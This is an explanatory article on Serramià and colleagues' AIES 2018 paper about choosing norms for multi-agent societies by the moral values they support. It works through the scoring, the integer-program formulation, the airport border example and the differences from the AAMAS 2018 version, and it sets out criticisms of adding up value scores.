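# "Exploiting Moral Values to Choose the Right Norms" (Serramià and co-authors, AIES 2018)

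## Why choosing norms is treated as an ethical problem

"Exploiting Moral Values to Choose the Right Norms" is about how an authority should choose rules, or norms, for a society when it cannot enact every rule on offer. The society may consist of people, software agents, or both. Serramià and co-authors treat the choice as an ethical one because they think the authority should favour norms that support the moral values its society ranks highest. They then express the choice as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

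### Origins of the paper

A March 2017 preprint by Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, proposed choosing norms by how many of the candidates they represent, what they cost, and the moral values they support. Two months later, the same five authors published a short version with the same title at AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, but kept only representation and cost. The moral values went into the AIES paper, which Carlos Ansotegui of the University of Lleida joined as sixth author. Marc Serramia, then a student, also wrote a two-page summary of the work for the AIES student programme, *Ethics in norm decision making* (2018). It names the AIES paper as the place where the group introduced moral values, although the preprint already had a section on them.

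The talk opened the conference's first research session, on the morning of 2 February. AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists the session's theme as value alignment and gives each speaker ten minutes, including questions. It lists Maite Lopez-Sanchez as first author and Serramia as second, but the proceedings reverse that order. The bibliographic record in dblp's *AIES 2018* lists Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez, Juan A. Rodriguez-Aguilar, Javier Morales, Michael Wooldridge and Ansotegui. Citations to "Lopez-Sanchez et al. 2018" and "Serramia et al. 2018" may therefore refer to the same paper.

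Neither order shows where the idea came from. Serramia later wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, *Value-aligned norm selection* (2021), under the fuller name Serramia Amoros, and thanks Wooldridge in the acknowledgements for thinking of the idea first. The thesis also gives the most detailed account of why anyone should want to choose norms this way.

### Norms, agents and values

A norm is a rule that permits, obliges or prohibits an action for a given group of agents. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues write it as θ(ρ, ac), where θ is the permission, obligation or prohibition, ρ is the group it applies to and ac is the action. For example, the airport rule that foreign visitors must fill in a form becomes Obligation(visitors, fill in form). The notation is deliberately simple and leaves out the circumstances in which a norm applies and any penalty for breaking it.

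A multi-agent system is a set of autonomous agents, software or human, that act in a shared environment, such as human drivers and self-driving cars on the same road. Each agent has its own destination, and norms such as driving on the right keep them from getting in one another's way.

Moral values are more general than norms. Serramia describes them as "abstract objects that help us discern right from wrong"; respect, equality and safety are typical. In their longer paper, *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (July 2018), Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a funeral. Wearing dark clothes is a norm tied to that kind of occasion, and they say it promotes the value of respect. They add that dress conventions differ between cultures. Two societies can therefore share a value and still need different norms.

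A value preference is a society's judgement that one value matters more than another. A set of values ordered by such preferences is a value system. Serramia Amoros gives an example in which two agents travel to work and one finds litter blocking the path. An authority could permit agents to throw the litter aside, which is quick but may hit somebody. It could oblige them to carry the litter to a bin, which may make them late. Or it could prohibit them from hurting anyone when they throw it. Throwing the litter aside promotes timeliness and demotes civility, while carrying it to the bin does the opposite, so the best rule depends on how the society ranks these values. A society that prizes civility should oblige agents to use the bin. If the agents belong to an emergency service, timeliness may matter more, which would make permission to throw the litter aside the better rule.

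### The authority's decision

Serramià and colleagues study an authority that already has a list of candidate norms, which citizens may have proposed or a program may have generated. They call the candidates "individually desirable", meaning that the authority would accept any one of them alone. It cannot accept them all, because some contradict each other, some repeat each other, and enacting and enforcing norms costs money. It has to choose a subset, which the researchers call a norm system.

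The practical motive is lawmaking with citizen participation. Reykjavik, Barcelona and Madrid had opened websites where residents could propose or discuss local policy, and New Zealand was consulting the public on family violence law and pensions. Madrid's site alone held more than two thousand proposals when Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues wrote. By November 2017, eleven completed consultations on the French site Parlement et Citoyens had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law. Serramia and colleagues argue that their model could help officials decide which of these to approve, for instance when one article favours open data and another favours data privacy, but they did not run the model on the French articles. Barcelona's city council helped to fund the thesis through a project on AI for its participation site, Decidim.

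### The case for making values explicit

In a society whose members mostly follow its norms, whoever chooses the norms also largely chooses what the members do, which can help or harm others. Serramia Amoros concludes that a designer who selects the norms of a system constrains the ethical behaviour of the agents in it. This is true even if the designer was only trying to avoid collisions or save money. Serramia Amoros grants in the thesis that legislators may well have ethics in mind when they make rules, but they seldom state which values they are weighing. If the choice has ethical consequences, it is better to write the values down so that others can inspect and dispute them.

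The group's airport example shows why choosing norms is an ethical problem more clearly than the general argument does, though the group does not use it for that purpose. In the version without moral values, an authority chooses between letting all passengers cross the border freely and making them register their passports or fill in forms. Free passage has a cost of 0, and the software returns it as the best choice. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues then raise that cost to 6, above the budget of 5, on the ground that an unchecked border may cause political problems with neighbouring countries. The software now returns passport registration. Whether free movement should give way to security is an old political and moral dispute, but in this example the result depends on the cost assigned to free passage. That cost can include social implications and political correctness as well as money, provided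 they can be quantified, so an official who reads the result cannot tell how much of the figure is expense and how much is moral judgement.

An authority that lists the values separately still has to decide how much weight to give them against cost. But it makes that decision openly, so a critic can say which part of it was wrong.

Serramià and colleagues add a philosophical argument that law and ethics are both systems of recommendations about which actions are right or wrong, with law using norms and ethics resting on values. Because norms and values apply to the same actions, one can reasonably ask whether a particular norm promotes or demotes a particular value. The paper also cites growing public demand for ethics in automated decisions, including a committee of the engineers' association IEEE on embedding values in autonomous systems. This demand explains why the paper suited a new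 conference on AI and ethics, but the argument about actions matters more, because norms could not be measured against values if the two had nothing in common.

The group then adopts the guiding principle that a norm system is better the more preferred the values it supports. The principle appears in the preprint and the longer 2018 paper, and Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar still follow it in a later paper, *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*. It is hard to dispute when each option supports a single value. If a society prefers free movement to safety and nothing else is at stake, it should let people through. The principle is much less definite when one norm system supports the top value and another supports several lesser ones. The choice then depends on how the group turns the ranking into scores.

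### What earlier designers of norms aimed at

Computer scientists had been designing norms for agent societies since the 1990s, but with aims other than ethical ones. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues list minimality, simplicity, compactness, liberality and stability. Roughly, a minimal set of norms forbids only what is necessary, and a simple one requires little of the agents who follow it. A compact set contains few norms. A liberal set leaves agents as much freedom as coordination allows, and a stable set lasts because agents gain nothing by abandoning it. Four of the six AIES authors had worked on compact and liberal norms.

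These are sensible engineering goals, but a set of rules can be short, stable and easy to follow and still be unjust. Liberality comes closest to an ethical aim because it protects freedom of action, but it makes freedom the aim for every society. The new approach would treat freedom as one value among several, and a society could rank safety above it.

Serramià and co-authors believed that nobody had yet selected norms by the values those norms support. But they acknowledged that argumentation researchers, including Trevor Bench-Capon, had already modelled values and preferences among those values, and they adapted some of Bench-Capon's definitions.

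### What the authority has to supply

Before any calculation can start, the decision maker must enter a set of moral values, rank them strictly, with no ties, and say which norms support which values. "Exploiting Moral Values to Choose the Right Norms" takes these inputs as given, and nothing in its procedure tests whether the values are good. If a society ranks obedience above fairness, the procedure will choose norms that reflect that ranking. When the paper describes norms as "aligned" with values, it means aligned with the ranking the decision maker entered.

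Leaving out a value matters as much as ranking values badly. The only values in the airport example are free movement and safety, so a form only for foreign visitors and a form only for local passengers get equal credit for supporting safety. Many people would object to one or both as unequal treatment, but the calculation can reflect that objection only if someone has included equality among the values.

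Serramià leaves open how to learn a society's ranking of values. In the summary, he suggests mining it from what people say, but concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this or how to combine many people's views into one ranking. Serramià and colleagues propose a shortcut, which is to take the priorities from an elected government's programme. This has some democratic justification, but party programmes rarely state that one value outranks another, and people who voted for other parties live under the same norms. The litter example avoids the difficulty by comparing an individualist society with a collectivist one, whereas most real societies contain both kinds of people.

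The software also takes a list of candidate norms as input. It chooses only from this list, so it cannot generate a better norm that nobody proposed.

### Rules for a society and lessons for one agent

The value alignment problem is the task of making AI systems act in line with human values. In a later article, Serramia et al. divide it into several problems, and distinguish enacting norms that foster good behaviour from studying how an agent can learn to choose value-aligned actions for itself. Work on learning usually concerns a single agent. An engineer rewards it for good conduct, or has it infer people's values by observing their behaviour. Other talks in the New Orleans session were closer to this approach. AIES lists a talk by Ryan Carey on a framework in which a machine learns a person's goals by cooperating with that person, and one by Collin Johnson and Benjamin Kuipers on robots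 that learn social norms for moving among people.

In the norm-selection approach, an agent only has to comply with the norms. It does not need to hold any values or know why a norm exists. This suits a society whose members are human or were built by many different makers, because the authority cannot retrain them all but can publish one set of rules for them. People can also read a norm and argue about it, which is much harder to do with what a trained agent has learned.

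The approach depends heavily on compliance, though. Serramia Amoros promises value-aligned actions only when agents follow the norms, and the notation for norms does not include penalties. Even perfect obedience can go wrong, because an authority that fixes rules in advance cannot foresee every case. Some researchers therefore want agents that can reason about the values behind a norm and recognise when to break it. An authority could combine both approaches, using well-chosen norms for ordinary cases and agents that understand the exceptions.

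## How the paper scores and selects norms

The AIES paper turns a society's ranking of values into numbers, scores each candidate norm by the values it supports, and uses a solver to find the best set of norms the authority can afford. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues had already set out the whole calculation in the 2017 preprint. Serramia describes the AIES paper as using the same value score and optimisation problem, so the preprint's airport border control example also illustrates the AIES method.

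### The norm net

The airport authority has five candidate norms. Their costs are made up but roughly reflect what each norm requires. Passport registration needs machines and a few staff, while forms need people to collect and process them.

| Norm | Rule | Value it supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | All passengers may cross the border | Free movement | 0 |
| n2 | All passengers must register their passports | Safety | 2 |
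| n3 | All passengers must fill in a form | Safety | 5 |
| n4 | Local passengers must fill in a form | Safety | 2 |
| n5 | Visitors must fill in a form | Safety | 2 |

Two norms are exclusive if they are incompatible. Free passage (n1) excludes both passport registration (n2) and the form for everyone (n3), because the authority cannot let passengers walk straight through and also make them do something first. Two norms are substitutable if they are interchangeable, as n2 and n3 are, since either records who crosses the border. One norm generalises another if it subsumes the other. The form for everyone generalises the form for locals (n4) and the form for visitors (n5). The preprint calls n4 and n5 the children of n3.

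The candidate norms and the relations between them make up the norm net. A person has to state the relations, because the software does not read the norms. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of relations to future work.

Five candidate norms give 32 possible norm systems, including the empty one. A system is sound if it contains no conflicting or redundant norms. This rules out exclusive pairs, substitutable pairs, and any norm alongside another that generalises it, directly or through intermediate norms. If one norm can replace a second and the second can replace a third, a sound system contains at most one of the three. In the airport example, 12 non-empty systems are sound.

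### From a ranking to a score

In the preprint, a norm supports a value if the norm is meant to achieve a goal that promotes the value. Support depends on the norm's purpose, so a rule that requires a form for safety reasons supports safety even if nobody reads the form. Support has no degrees, and every norm must support at least one value.

Number the ranked values from v_1, the most preferred, downwards. Each value then receives the score

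u(v_i) = 1 + the sum of the scores of all values ranked below v_i.

Each value scores 1 more than the sum of all the scores below it, so it outweighs all the lower values combined. Four ranked values therefore score 1, 2, 4 and 8 from lowest to highest, with each score double the one below it.

A norm's value support is the sum of the scores of the values it supports. With four values, a norm that supports only the top one scores 8, more than the 7 scored by a norm that supports the other three. The value support of a norm system is the sum over its norms. This sum counts a value again for each norm that supports it, so enough norms supporting a minor value can outweigh one supporting a major value.

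The doubling also adds information that the ranking did not contain, since a society can rank free movement above safety without valuing it twice as much. The exact ratio doesn't matter when the authority compares two norms by their values alone, because any scale on which each value outweighs all lower ones combined would put the norms in the same order. It can matter once the authority adds value scores to costs.

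Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the score for a norm system has two properties. Responsiveness means that replacing a norm with one that has higher value support improves the system. For example, if free movement scores 2 and safety 1, replacing passport registration (n2) with free passage (n1) turns {n2, n4}, which scores 2, into {n1, n4}, which scores 3. This holds because the swap changes only one term in the sum. Monotonicity means that adding a norm always improves the system, because every norm supports at least one value and so adds at least 1.

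Responsiveness is easy to accept, but monotonicity is more doubtful because it makes any extra rule an improvement, whatever the rule does. For example, making local passengers fill in a form adds a point even in a society that puts free movement first, because the form supports safety and this version of the method cannot subtract for the burden on free movement. Only the soundness constraints and the costs limit the number of norms.

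### The integer program

The solver needs the problem as a set of yes/no variables, some constraints and a quantity to maximise. The variable x_i is 1 if the authority enacts norm n_i and 0 if it does not. Each forbidden pair becomes an inequality that prevents both variables from being 1. For the airport, the constraints are:

- exclusivity: x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 and x_1 + x_3 ≤ 1
- substitutability: x_2 + x_3 ≤ 1
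- generalisation: x_3 + x_4 ≤ 1 and x_3 + x_5 ≤ 1
- not all children of a norm at once: x_4 + x_5 < 2
- budget: 2x_2 + 5x_3 + 2x_4 + 2x_5 ≤ 5

Serramià and co-authors want the chosen system to represent as many candidate norms as possible. If they only counted norms, two narrow norms would score higher than one broad norm that covered more. They therefore give each norm a representation power, which is higher for more general norms, and offer two ways to calculate it. A norm's inclusion power is the number of norms below it plus one for itself, so n3 has 3 and the other four norms have 1 each. Generalisation power is 1 for each norm at the top of a hierarchy, and a parent's power is divided equally among its children, so n3 has 1 while n4 and n5 have ½ each.

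If representation is the only aim, inclusion power selects {n3}, while generalisation power produces a four-way tie between sets that pair either free passage or passport registration with one of the narrower forms. In the preprint, the decision maker chooses which measure to use.

The full objective combines representation, cost and values:

w_r × (representation power ÷ R_max) + w_c × (y − cost ÷ b) + w_v × (value support ÷ V_max)

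The weights w_r, w_c and w_v express how much the authority cares about each criterion, and add up to 1. The divisors put the criteria on comparable scales. R_max is the total representation power of the norms that have no norm above them, b is the budget, and V_max is the total value support of all the candidates.

The variable y is 1 if the system contains at least one norm and 0 if it is empty. Without y, an empty system would get the full score for low cost. Suppose free passage costs 6 and is unaffordable, and the three weights are equal. The empty system would then score 0.333 and beat the best remaining option, which scores 0.322. With y, the empty system scores 0, so the solver will almost always recommend at least one norm if the authority can afford any. The authority therefore has to decide beforehand whether the society needs a new norm at all.

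Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues call the result a linear program because the objective and constraints are linear. More exactly, it is an integer linear program, because an authority either enacts a norm or doesn't. Serramia Amoros uses the term "binary integer program" for later encodings in the thesis. Computers can solve ordinary linear programs quickly even when they are large, but requiring whole numbers can make a problem much harder.

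The preprint also shows how to handle norms already in force. The authority adds them to the norm net and either fixes their variables at 1, which keeps them, or lets the solver drop them. In the example, the airport already prohibits unattended luggage and requires passport control. Passport control excludes free passage, so free passage is impossible if the existing norms must stay. If the solver can drop them and the authority considers only generalisation power and cost, the preprint's solution keeps the luggage rule and replaces passport control with free passage. If the cost of free passage is raised to 6, the solution keeps both existing norms.

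### Why the problem is hard

The number of norm systems doubles with each new candidate norm. A list of 100 norms has about 10^30 subsets, far too many to check one by one. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem in the large class NP, and nobody has found such a method.

The proof uses maximum independent set, a problem known to be NP-hard. Given a collection of points, some of them joined by lines, the problem is to find the largest set of points in which no two are joined. To turn this into norm selection, each point becomes a norm, each line becomes an exclusivity relation, and every norm gets a representation power of 1. A sound norm system is then a set of points with no lines between them, and the system with the most representation power is the largest such set. A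 method that always selected norms quickly would therefore also solve maximum independent set quickly.

The preprint gives this proof only for representation power, but the same argument works for values. If every norm supports the same value, value support is the number of norms selected, and maximising it is again the maximum independent set problem.

The preprint describes exclusivity as intransitive. On a strict reading, this would forbid three norms that all exclude one another, but the proof allows any pattern of lines. The NP-hardness result holds either way, because maximum independent set remains NP-hard when no three points are all joined to one another.

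NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are easier. Solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi, which the group names, can temporarily allow fractional answers to see how good a solution could be. They then discard whole groups of subsets that cannot beat the best one found so far.

### The airport example worked through

Suppose the society ranks free movement above safety and the authority cares only about values. Free passage scores 2 and each of the other norms scores 1. Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues report two best systems, {n1, n4} and {n1, n5}, each with a value support of 3. Both let everyone cross and require a form from one group, either locals or visitors. They tie because the two form requirements count equally toward safety.

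The preprint does not work the example with all three criteria together, but its formula makes this easy to do. With equal weights, a budget of 5 and inclusion power, R_max is 5 and V_max is 6. Nine non-empty systems satisfy all the constraints:

| Norm system | Representation | Cost term | Values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {n1} | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.511 |
| {n1, n4} or {n1, n5} | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
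| {n2}, {n4} or {n5} | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.167 | 0.322 |
| {n2, n4} or {n2, n5} | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.311 |
| {n3} | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.256 |

The total is the average of the other three columns. Free passage alone has the highest total, but only by about 0.011. Adding a form for one group improves representation and value support, but its cost of 2 slightly outweighs those gains.

A heavier weight on values reverses the result. If values count for half and the other two criteria for a quarter each, free passage with one form scores 0.500 and free passage alone scores 0.467. When representation and cost have equal weights, the result reverses once the weight on values passes 0.375, slightly above one third. Oddly, this society prizes free movement above safety, yet the airport gains a form when the authority gives more weight to society's values. This happens because value support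 is monotonic, so the form adds to it and takes nothing away.

The budget can also change which norm system wins. With equal weights, raising it from 5 to 5.5 makes free passage with one form the winner, although the authority could already afford that system. The formula divides cost by the budget, so a larger budget makes every expense count for less. An official may not realise that the budget affects the importance of cost as well as limiting spending.

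With margins this small, norm systems can also tie. When the authority considers only inclusion power and cost, with equal weights and a budget of 10, Serramià and co-authors report {n1, n4} and {n1, n5} as the best systems. By their formula, {n1} scores 0.6, the same as those two. An authority that wants to see every tied system would have to set the solver to list them all.

### Where the definitions and constraints disagree

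The system {n1, n4, n5} lets everyone cross and requires forms from both locals and visitors. It is sound by the preprint's definition because none of the three relations holds between any two of its norms. It costs 4, which is within the budget, and its value support is 4, higher than that of the two systems reported as best. The solver excludes it because of the constraint against selecting all the children of a norm.

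That constraint makes sense at this airport because locals and visitors together make up all the passengers, so enacting n4 and n5 amounts to enacting n3, which conflicts with free passage. But a norm's children do not always cover everything it covers. A general rule about vehicles might have narrower versions for cars and lorries but none for motorcycles. The constraint would still forbid enacting both narrower versions, even though together they would not amount to the general rule.

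The constraint causes more trouble when a norm has only one child. It requires that fewer than all of a norm's children be selected, so an only child can never be selected. If nobody had proposed a form for visitors, for example, the authority could never choose the form for locals, even by itself. This contradicts the preprint's statement that any single norm satisfies the constraints. As printed, the constraint also applies to norms with no children, where it requires 0 to be less than 0. Applying it only to norms with at least two children would fix both faults.

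A more interesting difficulty is that conflicts do not pass from a general norm to its children. The norm net records a conflict between free passage and the rule that everyone must fill in a form, but none between free passage and the narrower rule that locals must fill one in. Under {n1, n4}, locals may therefore simply cross and must also fill in a form. Under {n1, n5}, the same contradiction applies to visitors.

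One could defend this by treating the form for locals as an exception to the permission, though the preprint's notation has no way to mark one. Lawyers often write a general permission and then limit it for one group. Visitors would still cross freely, whereas the form for everyone would leave nothing of the permission. But the score does not reflect an exception, since the system {n1, n4} receives full credit for free movement although locals no longer enjoy it.

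The alternative is to add the missing conflicts to the norm net by hand. Free passage would then have to be selected on its own, with a value support of 2. If value support were the only criterion, it would tie with passport registration plus one form, even though the society ranks free movement first. With all three criteria weighted equally, free passage would still be selected.

### What the published paper adds to the preprint

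The AIES paper seems to add very little to the preprint's calculation. Serramià credits it with a strict ranking of values, the doubling score, and value support as a further objective alongside representation and cost, but all three appear in the preprint. Serramià's account gives ethics more prominence than the preprint does, which introduces moral values as one more criterion after representation and cost.

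The preprint's future work included negative support for values, partial rankings (which leave some values unordered), and tests of how hard the problems are in practice. Serramia still describes all of these as work in progress in the AIES summary. Serramia and colleagues addressed partial rankings, degrees of support and performance tests in the longer paper presented at AAMAS that July.

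## How the AAMAS 2018 paper differs

Five months after the AIES talk, Serramia and colleagues presented *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* at AAMAS in Stockholm. They kept the norm net, the constraints and the three-part objective, but changed how the calculation uses a society's values. The table's AIES column follows Serramia's summary, except for the formal guarantees, which Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues proved in the preprint.

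| | AIES paper | AAMAS paper |
|---|---|---|
| Value ranking | Strict, with no ties | Partial, with ties and incomparable values |
| Norm–value relation | A norm promotes a value or is unrelated to it | Support from −1 (total demotion) to 1 (total promotion) |
| Value score | 1 plus the scores of all lower values | A random number up to 1, plus the scores of the values immediately below |
| Formal guarantees | Responsiveness and monotonicity | Responsiveness only |
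| Experiments | Still in progress | Solving times for up to 5,000 norms |

Manel Rodriguez joined the six authors that AIES's *Accepted Papers* (2018) lists for the earlier paper. In the thesis, Serramia Amoros thanks Rodriguez for sharing knowledge of philosophy that led to the group's later definition of moral values.

The AAMAS paper does not cite the AIES paper among its 45 references. Serramia and colleagues cite only one of their own papers on choosing between candidate norms, the 2017 short paper. They call the use of moral values their main contribution, so someone who read only the AAMAS paper would not learn that they had already presented the idea. Timing explains the omission only in part. Oxford's repository lists the AAMAS paper as accepted on 24 January 2018, nine days before the AIES talk. But the paper's reference list says the researchers consulted the CPLEX and Gurobi websites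 on 28 February, so they were still editing it after the talk.

In a later thesis, Serramia Amoros credits the AIES paper with proposing values as an explicit criterion for choosing norms and discussing how new or fast-changing groups can establish them, and the AAMAS paper with turning the idea into an optimisation problem. But Serramia's AIES summary already describes that optimisation problem, with values included.

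### Degrees of promotion and demotion

The AIES method records only whether a norm promotes a value. It cannot represent Serramià's example, in which permitting a building in a park harms ecology, but less than permitting somebody to cut down a large forest. In the AAMAS version, the decision maker therefore rates each norm against each value from −1 to 1, with 0 for a norm that has no bearing on the value. The software calculates a norm's value support by multiplying each of its ratings by the corresponding value's score and adding up the results.

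Suppose ecology scores 2, prosperity scores 1, and both norms fully promote prosperity. If the norm on building in the park rates −0.3 for ecology, its support is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so it now counts in favour of a norm system that includes it. If the norm on felling the forest rates −1, its support is 1 − 2 = −1, so it counts against such a system.

The park norm is slightly beneficial at a rating of −0.4 and slightly harmful at −0.6, but few officials could defend one figure over the other. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar concede that such degrees are difficult to find and can bias the selection. This is one reason they later preferred a method that uses labels instead of numbers.

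Demotion also breaks monotonicity, the property that adding a norm always improves a norm system. In the airport example, the strict ranking gives free movement a score of 2 and safety a score of 1. If each norm fully promotes one value and fully demotes the other, free passage has a support of 2 − 1 = 1, and a form for locals has 1 − 2 = −1. Adding the form to free passage then lowers the total from 1 to 0, whereas in the promotion-only version it raised the total from 2 to 3.

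The new result makes more sense for a society that puts free movement first. Serramià and colleagues no longer claim monotonicity, but they prove responsiveness again by the same argument as in the preprint.

### Ties and incomparable values

With a strict ranking, an authority must place equality above or below transparency, for instance, even if it thinks they matter equally or doesn't know how they compare. Serramià and colleagues let the authority draw a graph instead. An arrow runs from a more preferred value to a less preferred one, and a plain line joins two equally preferred values. If no path connects two values, they are incomparable, meaning the authority can't tell which one is preferable or whether they are equal.

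Their example has four values. The society prefers v_1 to v_3 and likes v_1 and v_4 equally, while v_2 has no connection to the rest. Equal values must have the same preferences over other values, so v_4 also goes above v_3. The software then tosses a fair coin to replace the line between v_1 and v_4 with an arrow. Say v_1 comes out on top. Each value now receives the score

u(v_i) = ε_i + the sum of the scores of the values immediately below v_i,

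where ε_i is a random number above 0 and no greater than 1, which the software draws separately for each value. So v_3 scores ε_3, v_4 scores ε_4 + ε_3, and v_1 scores ε_1 + ε_4 + ε_3. The isolated value v_2 scores only ε_2.

Serramià and colleagues use random numbers so that two different sets of values will almost never have the same total. They consider the random draw fair because two equal values have the same chance of being favoured. Norm systems can still tie. For example, a form for locals and a form for visitors support the same values at the same rates, so they tie whatever numbers are drawn.

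### What the randomness costs

Suppose a society values free movement and safety equally, each border norm fully promotes one and fully demotes the other, and the authority judges by value support alone. If a coin toss favours free movement, the best system is free passage on its own. If it favours safety, the best system is passport registration plus a form for one group. Two officials who enter identical information could therefore get opposite border policies.

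The toss is fair over many decisions, but an authority may make this decision only once and cannot justify the result by its society's values. It would be better to give equal values equal scores. Every norm in this example would then have a support of 0, and the choice would depend on representation and cost.

The random draw also favours some incomparable values over others. In the four-value example, the authority declined to compare v_2 with any other value. If the random numbers are uniform, v_2 outscores v_3 half the time, v_4 one time in six and v_1 one time in twenty-four. A value scores higher when others are ranked below it, so one that the authority leaves unranked will usually end up near the bottom. Serramià and colleagues acknowledge that their random numbers make some optimal solutions more probable than others.

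Chance can affect the AAMAS result even when the authority strictly ranks the values. With three ranked values, the AIES scores are 4, 2 and 1, so a norm that promotes only the top value beats one that promotes the other two by 4 to 3. The AAMAS score for the top value is ε_1 + ε_2 + ε_3, while the other two together score ε_2 + 2ε_3. The norm that promotes the top value therefore wins only if ε_1 is larger than ε_3, which has an even chance of being true.

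An authority could limit the effect of the random draw by running the program many times and reporting how often each norm system is chosen, but Serramia and colleagues do not report doing this. In the thesis, Serramia Amoros drops the random draw, gives tied values equal scores, and doubles the score from each rank to the next. The drawback is that the authority can no longer leave values incomparable.

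### The border example recalculated

Serramià and colleagues apply the new method to the same five border norms. Free passage (n1) is rated 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the passport and form norms (n2 to n5) have the opposite ratings. The society prefers free movement to safety, and values are the only criterion. They report {n1, n4} and {n1, n5}, free passage plus one form, as the best systems, but their formulas give a different answer.

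Safety scores ε_2 and free movement scores ε_1 + ε_2. Free passage therefore has a support of (ε_1 + ε_2) − ε_2 = ε_1, and each of the other norms has −ε_1. The two reported systems each combine free passage with a form, so their support is ε_1 − ε_1 = 0, the same as enacting nothing. The system with the highest value support is {n1}, which contains only free passage.

The objective divides this raw sum by V_max, the total value support of all the candidates. Here V_max is ε_1 − 4ε_1 = −3ε_1, and dividing by this negative number reverses the order. The last column of this table shows the effect of dividing by a positive number, 5ε_1, instead.

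| Norm system | Raw value support | Divided by −3ε_1, as printed | Divided by 5ε_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {n1} | ε_1 | −0.333 | 0.2 |
| {n1, n4} or {n1, n5} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {n2}, {n3}, {n4} or {n5} | −ε_1 | 0.333 | −0.2 |
| {n2, n4} or {n2, n5} | −2ε_1 | 0.667 | −0.4 |

As printed, the objective selects passport registration plus one form for a society that puts free movement first. A society that puts safety first would get the same scores, because reversing the ranking changes the sign of both the divisor and every norm's support. The society's ranking therefore has no effect on the result in this example. The proof of responsiveness doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the raw sum.

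Serramià and colleagues report the same answer that Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues found in the preprint, where norms could only promote values. Changing every −1 in the new example to 0 produces that answer again, whatever the random numbers are. The group probably carried the old result over without recalculating it.

Milder ratings could also make the reported answer correct, at least by the raw sum, but that would depend on which of ε_1 and ε_2 happened to be larger. If the form for locals had a rating of −0.5 for free movement, adding that form to free passage would raise the total when ε_2 was larger than ε_1 and lower it when ε_2 was smaller.

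A corrected divisor would have to be positive and should stay well away from zero when promotions and demotions cancel out. If free passage and passport registration were the only candidates, V_max would be ε_1 − ε_1 = 0, and the software could not calculate the objective. One solution is to add up the norms' supports, ignoring their signs, which gives the 5ε_1 in the table. The value term then always lies between −1 and 1. This divisor is zero only if no norm has any value support, positive or negative, and in that case the authority can leave the term out.

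### Solving times

The experiments measure how long a solver takes to find the best norm system on a PC with an Intel Core i5 processor. For the first 27,000 runs, Serramià and colleagues left values out and gave representation and cost equal weight. They generated artificial norm nets with about 500, 1,000 and 5,000 norms, and varied the shape of the generalisation hierarchies, the number of exclusivity relations and the budget. They ran each of the 270 resulting combinations 100 times.

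Solving time depended heavily on the ratio of generalisation to exclusivity relations. The solver finished almost at once when the ratio was high, slowed sharply as it approached zero, and took longest on nets with no generalisation relations. Serramia and colleagues explain that choosing a general norm lets the solver discard every norm below it. Exclusivity relations, which in these nets joined only the norms at the top of each hierarchy, lead the solver to check the narrower norms as well.

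The experiment cannot fully separate the two effects, because the generator created more exclusivity relations when there were fewer generalisation relations. A larger budget slowed the solver only slightly. In the hardest settings, average times reached 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000.

For the tests with values, the group used nets without generalisation and gave the three criteria equal weight. They included one value for every 33 norms, a proportion they had found to be the hardest, which means about 150 values for 5,000 norms. These are some of the median times:

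| How norms relate to values | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 s | 6.28 s | 199.39 s |
| At random | 1.67 s | 6.82 s | 227.27 s |
| 20% support the most preferred values, 80% the least | 1.67 s | 6.37 s | 190.91 s |
| 80% support the most preferred values, 20% the least | 1.68 s | 6.28 s | 221.99 s |

Random values raised the median solving time for 5,000 norms by about 14% and made no difference for 500. When most of the 5,000 norms supported the least preferred values, the solver was faster than with no values. Serramià and colleagues attribute this to those norms' low scores, which let the solver discard them. Norms with similar value support make the problem harder, because nothing guides the solver towards any particular one.

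They set every support rate in these tests to 1, so they did not test demotion. With only positive support, V_max could not become negative, and the tests could not have exposed the fault in the border example.

The results suggest a wait of seconds or minutes for a list as long as the 1,411 articles from all eleven French consultations. Preparing the input would take much longer, because any of the 994,755 pairs of articles might conflict or overlap, and somebody would have to set 14,110 support rates even with only ten values.

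## Whether adding up scores respects a society's values

Later work, much of it by the same group, gives two reasons to doubt that the AIES method respects a society's values. Because the method adds up scores, several norms that support a minor value can outscore one norm that supports a major value. To calculate the scores, the method also relies on the decision maker to supply a ranking of values and judgements about which norms promote them.

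### Three norms against one

Three of the AIES authors published the objection to summing in their 2020 paper on a qualitative approach. In a simplified version of their border example, a society ranks free movement above safety. One candidate norm supports free movement by letting everyone cross the border freely. Three other norms each support safety. One requires travellers to show a passport, another to pass a security check, and the third to fill in a customs form. The free-crossing norm is incompatible with all three, but the three are compatible with one another.

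Under the strict-ranking score, free movement is worth 2 and safety 1, so free passage scores 2 and the three checks together score 3. An authority that judges by values alone will enact the checks, even though its society puts free movement first. Adding more values to the ranking doesn't help, because the second value always scores half as much as the top one. Three norms that support only the second value will therefore always outscore one that supports only the top value.

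In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues call the winners in such cases "mediocre norms", which do nothing for the most preferred values but each add a little to the total. The total also depends on how people draft the candidate norms. On a participation website, a group that cares about safety could triple its score by submitting three narrow proposals instead of one broad one, unless somebody recorded the three as redundant.

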